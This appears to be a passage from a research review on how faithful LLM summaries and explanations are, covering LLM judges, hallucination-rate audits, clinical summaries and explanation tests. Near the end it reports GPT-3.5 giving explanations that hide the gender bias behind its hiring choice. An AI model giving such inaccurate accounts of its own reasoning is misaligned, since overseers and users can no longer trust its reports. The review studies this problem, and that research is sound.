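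Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged summaries under three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third told the judge to write notes with quoted passages, score the summaries from those notes alone, and only then choose.

| | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Evidence first |
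|---|---|---|---|
| Called the pair a tie when unlabelled | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after learning that the labels were swapped | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards a summary padded with repetition (percentage points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift towards a more confident tone (percentage points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

Padding and confident wording swayed judges more when the prompt involved listing criteria than when it asked for a direct verdict. Quoting evidence first worked much better, partly because it led judges to declare more ties. When the summaries are equal, though, a label may serve only as a tie-breaker, so these results don't show that it would outweigh a clear difference in accuracy.

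The explanations were less stable than the verdicts. Even when a verdict stayed the same, the judge often wrote a different explanation after seeing labels. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, between 25% and 43% of explanations matched the label in their wording, compared with 10% or less for the other three models. Tapwal and colleagues also report an average change in meaning of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, 0.5 means that two explanations are unrelated, so at these averages, explanations of the same verdict would have to be closer to opposites. The reported averages may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

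An explanation that changes with an irrelevant label can't be based on the texts alone. As with other counterfactual tests of explanations, passing this one proves less than failing it, because a judge could give the same invented reason every time. Tapwal and colleagues therefore call stability necessary but not sufficient.

### Tracing an error through the judge

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) examines the internal workings of two open judges, Themis and Prometheus, to see how an error in a summary affects the rating. GPT-4o planted one error in each news summary and recorded which words it changed. Four kinds of error affected the writing (prepositions, tenses, spelling and order), and four affected the content (names, numbers or dates, pronouns, and reversed meanings).

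The main technique is activation patching. The researchers run the judge on the clean summary and save its internal values. They then run it on the faulty summary, replace the values at one place with the saved ones, and measure how much of the original rating returns:

effect = (patched − faulty) / (clean − faulty).

An effect of 1 means that the replacement fully restores the rating, and 0 means that it changes nothing.

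Both judges, Themis and Prometheus, have 32 layers. The earliest layers register the changed word. Layers up to about the fifteenth compare words and pass the result to the last position in the prompt, where the model writes its answer. The later layers turn that result into a rating, which becomes readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The general model that Themis was trained from has a similar structure, so training it as a judge seems to have adjusted a structure that already existed.

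Themis's ratings are more worrying for anyone measuring support. They settled at 2 for wrong names and reversed meanings, but at 3 for wrong numbers and spelling mistakes. A judge asked to rate overall quality may treat an unsupported number as no worse than a spelling mistake.

This is good evidence that the two judges respond to the error itself when their ratings change. But Vasava and Jiang analysed only the pairs where the ratings changed, so the study does not explain why the judges miss errors. They also left the articles unaltered, and a judge that found a name implausible without checking the article might produce a similar trace.

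### How planted errors differ from real ones

A measure that misses planted errors will probably miss real ones too, but catching planted errors doesn't guarantee that it will catch real ones. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish errors that models make naturally, errors that researchers provoke, and errors that researchers construct. They argue that a score reflects both the detector and its benchmark, so a score on one kind of error may not hold for another.

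Gharsallah and colleagues checked the quality of their planted errors. Experts wrote faulty versions for 20 questions, and two evaluators compared these with the program's versions without knowing which were which. The evaluators had no clear preference in 82.5% of the comparisons. This shows that the program plants errors about as well as an expert does, but the errors experts plant may differ from the ones models make.

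Crude planted errors are easier to catch than subtle ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the overall meaning of an answer with its source. They raised no false alarms when the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, but on HaluEval they flagged every faithful text. Both sets of errors were planted, so the results contrast crude errors with subtle ones, rather than synthetic hallucinations with real ones as the paper claims. In a small test of document checking, *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) similarly reports that a model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 reversed claims.

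Planted errors can still be useful for training, as they were for FactCC. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector trained only on errors planted in scientific peer reviews. In a test on 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 genuine errors but also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound material, which would mean about 250 false alarms if each review counts once.

Gharsallah and colleagues, like Vasava and Jiang, plant errors by replacing correct details with wrong ones, which usually creates a contradiction. The biggest gap is that neither set of errors includes true statements that are missing from the source, which were GPT-5's most common departure from its sources. A checker could accept every such addition without lowering its score on either test.

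## How often current models write unsupported summaries

Researchers who audit recent models report error rates from under 2% to over 70%. They count different things (facts, sentences or whole summaries) and use human readers, trained detectors or models prompted to act as judges, so readers need to know how a rate was measured to interpret it.

### Six kinds of conversation

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* tested 28 models on summarising 1,800 conversations, from short everyday chats to meetings and screenplays that average over 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million facts, roughly 22 per summary. Three other models checked these facts against the summaries, and the researchers discarded the 0.2% that DeepSeek-V3.2 had introduced when splitting them. DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged whether the conversation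 supported each remaining fact.

The table gives the percentage of unsupported facts for six of the models. The last column gives the percentage of the conversation's key facts that the summaries included.

| Model | Daily life | Screenplays | Healthcare | Meetings | All six kinds | Key facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 60 |
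| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 57 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.3 | 14.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 54 |

GPT-5 had the lowest overall rate of the 28 models, and GLM-Z1-9B had the highest. The gap between them is 5.4 points, only slightly more than the 5.1-point gap between GPT-5's results on meetings and on everyday chat. The researchers attribute the poor results on chat to how open-ended and informal it is. Friends also leave a lot unsaid, so a summary in full sentences may have to state things that the chat only implies.

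Models that reason before answering included more of the key facts but were no more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a slightly higher error rate than DeepSeek-V3, and 6.1% of the facts from the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B were rejected, compared with 4.7% for the non-reasoning version. GPT-5 included far more of the key facts than GPT-4o, but its slightly lower error rate was not a statistically significant improvement.

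To validate the judge, three graduate students checked the facts in 120 of the summaries, 20 from each kind of conversation. Against their majority verdicts, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a balanced accuracy of 0.871, compared with 0.774 for GPT-4o, the judge that earlier work had favoured. That is good by the standards of this field, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty when errors are rare. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected about 5% of facts on average, so it can't have wrongly rejected much more than 5% of the supported ones. If it was as accurate on the full collection as on the 120 summaries, it must therefore have missed at least a fifth of the unsupported ones. The true average share of unsupported facts would then be 7% if it raised no false alarms, and about 3% if it wrongly rejected 3% of supported facts.

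The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates. Two other judges, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2, ranked the models similarly on a sample of 8,400 summaries. But most of the models were within a point or two of each other, too close to choose between them on this evidence.

### Are people more faithful?

Some earlier studies found models' summaries more factually consistent than people's, usually by checking both against the source alone. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, argue that this method is unfair to people because it counts every addition as an error, whether it is useful background or made up. They believe that human writers more often add information deliberately to give context, while models more often invent it, so the method lowers people's scores more.

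Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The five datasets included very long documents, sets of documents, and European legal texts in 24 languages. Four automatic methods (FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact) split the summaries into claims and checked them against outside knowledge instead of the source. The human summaries scored higher on all four, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average.

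The researchers also repeated the check using only the source. Human summaries scored below the models' average on just one of the five datasets, SciNews, and recovered when outside knowledge counted as support. SciNews was also the only dataset where the prompt invited models to explain specialist terms. On the other four, the prompts told models to add nothing, and people did at least as well as the average model even on the source-only check. How people compare with models on this check therefore seems to depend a lot on what kind of summary the writer was trying to produce.

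The explanation based on motives is harder to accept because a score shows whether an addition is true, not why it was added. That explanation also fits poorly with Ding and colleagues' results for GPT-5, whose additions were mostly true. A check against outside knowledge measures factuality, so a true claim can pass even if the source does not contain it.

Human ratings, which don't depend on claim checkers, support the main result. Three crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. They rated summaries written by people 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of every model on faithfulness and informativeness, but found GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries more coherent. Crowdworkers have tended to give clumsy writing lower scores for accuracy too, so style is unlikely to explain why the human summaries scored higher on faithfulness. The human lead grew when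 Liu and colleagues had people write new summaries that no model could have seen in training.

### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

The best-known ongoing audit comes from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Each model summarises a fixed, unpublished set of articles, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries scoring below 0.5. Refusals don't count as errors, but Vectara reports them separately so that readers can see whether a model's rate might be low because it declined the difficult articles.

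Half the articles in the original version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* were shorter than about 217 words. By August 2025 the top models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1%, too close together for a useful comparison. Vectara then built a new set of over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. In the results published at launch in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

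Vectara attributes those models' higher rates to the harder articles, but it also rewrote the prompt, which now forbids any inference, and used the commercial version of its detector. The old and new rates differ because of all three changes, not because the models became less faithful.

The detector may also have understated models' error rates on the old leaderboard. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of them from Vectara, tested the open version of HHEM on four datasets with human labels. Its balanced accuracy on whole summaries averaged 65.8%. If it did no better on the leaderboard's articles, a reported error rate of 1% would mean it missed at least two-thirds of the faulty summaries.

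Their alternative, FaithJudge, prompts a language model to judge a summary, using human annotations of other summaries of the same article as examples. The prompt includes the words that annotators marked, the matching passages in the source and the type of fault. Tamber and colleagues tested it on FaithBench, which has human labels for ten summaries of each of 75 articles. FaithJudge judged each summary with the other nine as examples. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%. Without the examples, it was 68.8% with the same model, the best result of any earlier method.

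That test left out borderline summaries. The table shows what FaithJudge did with all 750.

| Annotators' label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 13% |

Tamber and colleagues write that FaithJudge tends to report too few hallucinations. For three of the ten models, it did flag fewer summaries than annotators had labelled unwanted. Across all ten, however, it flagged 421 summaries and annotators had labelled 396 unwanted, so its false alarms roughly offset the errors it missed.

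FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the annotators' ranking. When every type of fault counted, FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the annotators, while the old Vectara leaderboard ordered 16 differently. FaithJudge only works once people have annotated several summaries of each article, so it suits a fixed test, but a company could not use it to monitor summaries of new documents.

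The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) includes a leaderboard on which the rate of unsupported responses ranges from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, with DeepSeek-R1 at 9.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.1%. These rates cover answers and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries. They are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers excluded every RAGTruth source on which none of the original six models had made an error.

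### Clinical summaries and the severity of errors

Clinicians can judge both whether a statement is supported and whether an error could harm someone. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from model-written consultation notes, and reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Changing prompts and workflows brought major errors below rates previously reported for human note-takers.

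These figures pool 18 experimental set-ups, so they don't describe any one product. Asgari and colleagues work for Tortus AI, a London company. The rate also looks small because it is per sentence. If errors were independent, 26% of twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination.

The problem looks much worse when whole summaries are counted. In 2024 the medical news site MDedge reported a study by the company Mendel in which almost every summary of a patient's records by GPT-4o or Llama 3 contained at least one hallucination. Published rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies.

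Neither way of counting shows how serious the errors are. MDedge quotes a researcher who had seen summaries that listed "no known drug allergies" for patients with drug allergies. This counts as a single false statement, but it could lead to a dangerous prescription. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, small models summarised reports of procedures to remove clots from stroke patients' arteries. Their hallucination rates were 23% to 25%. Of the hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side for the vessel and another 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. The researchers suspect that these terms appear so often in the reports that models combine them wrongly. Such errors are easy to overlook because they use words that belong in the report. A score based on the share of supported facts gives them no extra weight.

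Average ratings can also hide the serious cases. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 evaluation, reports that clinical reviewers gave the model's notes an average of 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and physicians' notes 4.90. Thirteen of the 150 correctness ratings for the model's notes were 3s, the lowest score any reviewer gave, compared with two for the physicians' notes. The model's notes also scored lower for patient safety, at 4.06 against 4.50.

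Few studies of medical summarisation analyse the risks to patients. A review of 30 such studies, cited in the same checklist, found only one that did.

Additions remain the main problem in at least one newer audit, *Faithful by Design* (2026). An annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs about clinical trials on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. Scores were similar for all three intended audiences, although summaries for lay readers need more explanation and so might be expected to contain the most additions. The audit had only one annotator, so it did not measure how far another reader would agree.

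### Conclusions that grow in the summary

A summary can misreport a study by drawing broader conclusions than the original, even if it invents no numbers or names. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this error. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were already receiving certain treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the time limit, and wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

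Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as broadening a finding if it dropped the limits on who was studied, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned the finding into a recommendation. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The table gives the percentage of texts with at least one such broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and for summaries that four of the models wrote under three prompts.

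| Text | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. Most of the changes added broad conclusions rather than removing them. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o added one to 48 summaries and removed one from only three.

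They also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries were significantly broader than the articles, while the experts' were not. The paper describes the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely than the experts' to contain broad conclusions, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. For example, the paper puts Llama 3.3's odds of a broad conclusion at 39 times those of the original abstracts, but its table shows broad conclusions in 89% of Llama 3.3's summaries and 20% of the abstracts, a ratio of about four and a half.

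Some of these changes would not count as unsupported under other definitions. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and a summary said that the results "suggest" it does not significantly increase them. Many annotators would accept that summary. The dulaglutide summary is more serious because a doctor might prescribe the drug to patients unlike those in the trial. Peters and Chin-Yee count both changes the same way, so their rates measure how often models broaden conclusions, not how often the broader conclusions are dangerous.

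### What makes the rates differ

OpenAI's GPT-4o is no longer a current model, but it appears in enough audits to show how much the measured rate of unsupported summaries depends on the method. The audits tested different releases of it.

| Texts | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | A fact that the judge finds unsupported | 3.7% of facts |
| Texts on the FaithJudge leaderboard | A hallucination found by FaithJudge, or an invalid response | 15.9% of texts |
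| FaithBench summaries | Unwanted content found by annotators | 39% of summaries |
| FaithBench summaries | Any unwanted, questionable or benign content | 66% of summaries |
| Summaries of medical abstracts | A broad conclusion that the abstract lacks | 48% of summaries |

Counting unsupported facts rather than summaries could account for most of the gap between the first row and the others. If a summary has 22 facts, each with an independent 3.7% chance of being unsupported, it has a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported fact. The two FaithBench rows use the same summaries and annotators, so the 27-point gap between them comes from their different definitions. FaithBench's rates are also higher because it deliberately selects difficult cases.

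Vectara found that models hallucinate more on longer articles, but it reports a rate per summary, and its prompt lets a summary be up to a fifth as long as the article. A longer article therefore allows more sentences that could be wrong. In the conversation study, which counted single facts, GPT-5 made fewer errors on long meetings than on short chats. Longer sources may still make the task harder, as GLM-Z1-9B's results on screenplays suggest, but a rate per summary can't separate that effect from the effect of longer summaries.

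Differences between models are easiest to trust within one audit, where every model has the same documents, prompt and judge. For example, GLM-Z1-9B seems less faithful than GPT-5 on conversations, and Llama 3.3 broadens medical conclusions more than Claude. But these differences may not carry over to other tasks. GPT-5 had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on conversations (3.6% of facts against 4.4%), but a higher one on Vectara's new board (above 10% of summaries against 3.3%). GPT-5 also included 82% of the key facts in the conversations, compared with 57% for Flash Lite. If it was equally thorough on Vectara's articles, its summaries gave the detector more claims to reject, which may explain part of Flash Lite's lead.

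## Explanations checked against the evidence they cite

Unlike a summary, which reports what its source contains, an explanation uses a source to justify a decision, such as rating a politician's claim false or recommending a sweater. Many of the criteria researchers apply to explanations measure relevance or persuasiveness, not whether the source supports the explanation.

### Why a claim was rated false

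PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, ends its long report on each claim with a short justification of its verdict. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, trained a small model to imitate these justifications by picking four sentences from the report, which has 39 on average. A second version also learned to predict the verdict.

Because these models copy whole sentences, the main risk is that a sentence loses its context. For example, in one explanation a sentence begins "Of those permanent modifications", but the sentences before it mention only temporary ones.

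Three annotators ranked the two models' explanations and PolitiFact's own justifications for 40 claims. They ranked them for overall quality and on three narrower criteria:

- Coverage: the explanation includes the important points of the fact check.
- Non-redundancy: it contains nothing repeated or irrelevant.
- Non-contradiction: it contains nothing that contradicts the claim and the fact check.

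An explanation of why a claim is false has to contradict the claim, which complicates the use of non-contradiction, the criterion that sounds closest to support. This may be why the annotators agreed on non-contradiction slightly less than chance would predict (an alpha of −0.1, compared with 0.26 for coverage and 0.18 for non-redundancy). Two of them ranked PolitiFact's own justifications best on this criterion, and the third ranked them worst.

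Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, used entailment to define three kinds of coherence. For a claim C and an explanation made up of several sentences, they are:

- Strong global coherence: every sentence entails C.
- Weak global coherence: no sentence entails that C is false.
- Local coherence: no two sentences contradict each other.

None of these definitions mentions the article that the explanation is supposed to rest on, so an invented explanation can pass all three. A good explanation can also fail. One claim in their dataset is that expired pancake mix is dangerously toxic. Journalists rated it partly true, explaining that mouldy mix can cause life-threatening allergic reactions but that mix past its date is not inherently dangerous. The second point contradicts the claim, as it should, so the explanation lacks even weak global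 coherence. (Kotonya and Toni treat such contradictions as neutral when the claim was rated false, but not when the verdict was mixed.)

Kotonya and Toni also tested whether NLI models could replace human judges of coherence. Five people judged explanations of 25 claims, and three NLI models were run on the whole test set. People rated 77% of the journalists' explanations strongly coherent, while the NLI models classified at most 9% that way. The results don't fully support Kotonya and Toni's conclusion that NLI is reliable for the other two kinds of coherence. On weak global coherence, people scored the journalists' explanations 22 points above those of a model trained on health claims, but two of the three NLI models scored the trained model's explanations slightly higher.

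*Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares explanations with the evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo explained verdicts on political claims, and crowdworkers checked the explanations for nine types of error. Six are intrinsic or extrinsic errors about entities, events or noun phrases. The other three are overgeneralisation, poor reasoning and irrelevant evidence.

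The researchers illustrate the types with a claim that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list of political jokes. In the evidence, fact-checkers found no credible sign that he did, and web users credited Fritz Edmunds. An explanation that brings in Elon Musk contains an extrinsic error. One that accuses Edmunds of blaming Foxworthy overgeneralises, so it is also unsupported. But the examples of irrelevant evidence and poor reasoning both match the evidence. The first is that Foxworthy is famous for his "redneck" jokes, and the second repeats the evidence almost word for word.

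An explanation counts as unfaithful if it contains any of the nine errors. Sixteen of the 20 explanations did, which the paper describes as 80% containing "hallucinated details". Some of the 16 may have contained only irrelevant remarks.

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the explanations through debate. One copy of the model checks for errors using the list of error types, and another checks without it. Each revises its feedback based on the other's until a third copy judges that the two agree. A fourth copy then rewrites the explanation. Faithful explanations rose from four to six out of 20, too small a gain to show that debate works. The total number of errors fell from 25 to 17, which is more promising.

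The automatic scores were of little use. GPT-4 Turbo gave every method an average of at least 4.7 out of 5, and its scores had a correlation of at most 0.15 with human judgements. When the explaining model had to reason step by step first, people found 42 errors instead of 25, yet those explanations scored higher under three of the four scoring prompts. Both models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current judges.

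In *RW-Post* (2025), a study of fact-checking social media posts, three annotators gave each explanation separate scores for misused evidence, unsupported or invalid inference, and whether the verdict was well supported. The first score, however, combines fabricated evidence with real but irrelevant evidence.

The table shows which criteria would catch an invented fact that happened to fit the verdict.

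| Study | Criterion | What annotators or models compare the explanation with | Catches the invented fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | Coverage, non-redundancy | Important points of the fact check | No |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Non-contradiction | The claim and the fact check | Only if the fact check says otherwise |
| Kotonya and Toni | Global coherence | The claim | No |
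| Kotonya and Toni | Local coherence | Its own sentences | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Extrinsic errors, overgeneralisation | The evidence | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Poor reasoning, irrelevance | The claim and the argument | No |
| *RW-Post* | Misused evidence | The evidence | Yes |

### Why a product was recommended

Some recommendation systems give a reason for each recommendation, for example that a shopper would like a sweater because of its cute design. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) used Amazon reviews of toys, clothes, beauty products, sports equipment and phones to test six models that write such reasons.

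The reference for each explanation comes from the user's review of the product. A language model extracts the opinions that explain the rating, and a program joins them into a paragraph. From one sweater review, the model extracts three statements: the design is really cute, the material feels cheap, and the sweater runs true to size. It leaves out details such as the sweater being a gift.

The researchers also split the model's explanation into statements. Let e be the reference, with m statements s₁ to s_m, and let e′ be the model's explanation, with n statements s′₁ to s′_n. If f(s, t) is a language model's score for how well text t supports statement s, then

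precision = [f(s′₁, e) + … + f(s′_n, e)] / n

recall = [f(s₁, e′) + … + f(s_m, e′)] / m.

Precision measures how much of the explanation the reference supports, and recall measures how much of the reference the explanation covers. Suppose a model writes that the user would like the sweater for its cute design and its warm wool. The reference supports one of these two statements, so precision is 50%. The explanation covers one of the three statements in the reference, so recall is 33%.

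The models' explanations had BERTScores of 0.81 to 0.90, which suggests that they closely resembled the references. But average precision ranged from 4% to 33%, and average recall from 0.3% to 30%. Part of the resemblance may come from the few stock phrases that the program uses to build every reference, such as "The user would appreciate this product because".

Kabongo and Guigue interpret the low precision as frequent hallucination, but that interpretation depends on each model's inputs, which the paper does not list. The paper defines the task as predicting the user's rating and the reasons for it, and a model given the review would have nothing to predict. The models therefore probably did not receive the review, in which case it is not the source of their explanations.

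If so, low precision can reflect either unsupported content or a failure to predict the user's opinion. The statement about warm wool would lower the score even if the product description mentioned wool, because this user did not. A lucky guess that the sweater runs true to size would raise the score, even if the model had no information about sizing. Measuring support would require comparing each explanation with what the model received, which might include product details or earlier reviews.

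The ranking of the models also depends on the scoring method. One version of precision uses a language model to compare each statement with the whole reference. A second version uses an NLI model to compare it with each statement in the reference and takes the best match. On phones, a 2017 model called NRT ranked last of the six with the language model (11%) but first with the NLI model (25%), while XRec, the newest, went from first (32%) to last (10%). Kabongo and Guigue note that a model can raise its precision by writing a few statements that are common in reviews, and NRT's recall on phones was below 4% by either method.

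A third version subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. XRec's average precision was below zero in four of the five categories, so its statements contradicted the users' opinions more than they matched them. That makes for a bad recommendation to a shopper, but it doesn't show that the model misreported anything it had read.

### Why a summary was flagged

*FaithLens* uses rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter checker to explain its verdicts. The checker earns one point for the right verdict and one for the right format. It earns a third if a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B without further training, reaches the right verdict after reading the document, the claim and the checker's explanation.

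An explanation can pass this test without being supported. For example, the summary gives Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 87, but the news report gives it as 92. If the checker's explanation wrongly stated that the report gives 94, the weaker model would probably still reject the summary, and the explanation would earn its point. An explanation might also earn the point just by stating the verdict. Since the weaker model has the document, it may also reach the right answer from the document despite a bad explanation.

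The researchers suspect that this last problem affects stronger models. When they replaced Llama with DeepSeek-V3.2, the average quality score of the trained checker's explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5 out of 100. They suggest that the stronger model could reach the right verdict despite a wrong explanation, so training rewarded wrong explanations. Llama could also reach the right verdict despite a wrong explanation when the claim was easy.

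Those quality scores do not measure support either. GPT-4.1 had the document when it rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but none of these criteria was whether the explanation reported the document correctly. It also rated only explanations of correct verdicts, so the scores do not show how misleading the checker's explanations are when the verdict is wrong.

*Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured usefulness and support separately. A version of GPT-3.5 summarised web pages as evidence about political claims, with or without worked examples in its prompt. People judged whether each summary was faithful to its page and whether the summaries answered questions that mattered to the fact check.

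| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries | 66.0% | 82.5% |
| Questions answered | 47.8% | 42.9% |

The less faithful summaries, those without examples, answered slightly more questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was inventing details that seemed to help. The difference is only eight of 161 questions, and the annotators did not agree well, so these summaries may not have been more useful. But they were unfaithful about twice as often, with no noticeable loss of usefulness.

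Hiding the source from readers doesn't solve the problem, because they can't detect an invented reason from the explanation alone. In a second test by Atanasova and colleagues, annotators judged from an explanation whether a claim was true or false. Both annotators were right for 40% of PolitiFact's justifications and for 24% to 30% of the models' explanations. This is a fair test of whether an explanation makes its verdict clear, but an explanation with a convincing invented reason would also score well.

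A better test of usefulness would include wrong verdicts. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how accurately a reader can tell from a model's justification whether the answer is correct. The measure weights right and wrong answers equally, so making every answer look right does not raise the score. Larger models and further training did not consistently produce better justifications. The two methods that improved justifications both added outside information. One compared a mathematical solution with alternative solutions, and the other checked facts against other sources.

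Planted errors allow a more direct check, because researchers know what the explanation should identify. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard correctly explained the error in more than half of the cases the researchers examined. In *SummExecEdit* (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model at detecting errors, with 73% accuracy, but no model scored above 0.49 on detecting and explaining them together. Models of that period could therefore often flag the right summary for the wrong reason, which detection accuracy alone would not have shown.

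### From supported sentences to a supported conclusion

Unlike most summaries, explanations argue for a conclusion. This makes them harder to check, because a source can support every sentence even when the conclusion does not follow.

One claim in Chen and colleagues' study is that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States. Their system collected four summaries, and the paper marks all of them as faithful. The summaries give death rates, and one places the United States 32nd in the world. An annotator concluded from them that the country does not have the highest number of gun deaths. That doesn't follow from a ranking by rate, because a populous country can have a lower rate than others and still have more deaths.

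An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Another claim was that emergency-room visits for illnesses such as salmonella spiked when San Francisco banned plastic grocery bags. One article reports a study that found a 46% increase in deaths from foodborne illness in the three months after the ban. Another says there are many questions about the study's methods and rates the claim mostly false. If both articles were the source, an explanation that quoted only the 46% figure would be fully supported, but many readers would accept the claim.

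In strict logic this could not happen. If a source entails some sentences and those sentences entail a conclusion, then the source entails the conclusion, whatever else it contains. The everyday kind of entailment used to measure support is different, because further reading can change what a person concludes. An explanation therefore needs to meet three conditions:

1. The source supports every sentence.
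2. The sentences together support the conclusion.
3. Nothing in the rest of the source undermines the conclusion.

Most measures developed for summaries test only the first condition. Splitting an explanation into single facts removes words such as "because" and "therefore", which makes the second condition harder to test. A checker could treat the verdict as one more fact and compare it with the source, but this would show only whether the verdict is right, not whether the stated reasons justify it. The third condition requires judging what the explanation leaves out.

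Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the verdict out of the summaries. When they asked for one summary of all the documents, the model often added its own verdict, and these verdicts were unreliable. They therefore had it summarise each document separately and trained another model to give the verdict. People could then check each summary against one document, but the system no longer stated how the evidence led to its verdict.

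## Explanations checked against the model's own decision

A source can support everything in an explanation even when the model decided for another reason. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations referred to the candidates' skills, personalities and ages, but never to their gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

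An entailment check would not catch this, because the explanation can still match the source. One explanation, for example, correctly stated that the question mentioned problem-solving skills only for the younger candidate. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a checker misreads Phyllis Schlafly's age in the news report as 94 and rejects the summary about her for that reason. An explanation that gave her age as 94 would be unsupported by the report but would accurately explain the verdict.

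### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, test explanations by changing the input.

1. A program inserts a word or short phrase into the input.
2. The model gives a new prediction and a new explanation.
3. If the prediction has changed, the program looks for the inserted words in the new explanation.
4. If they are missing, the new explanation counts as unfaithful.

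In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model labels the pair neutral because not all men are tall. The program then changes the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", and the model switches to contradiction. That is correct, since the suit is black, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the prediction.

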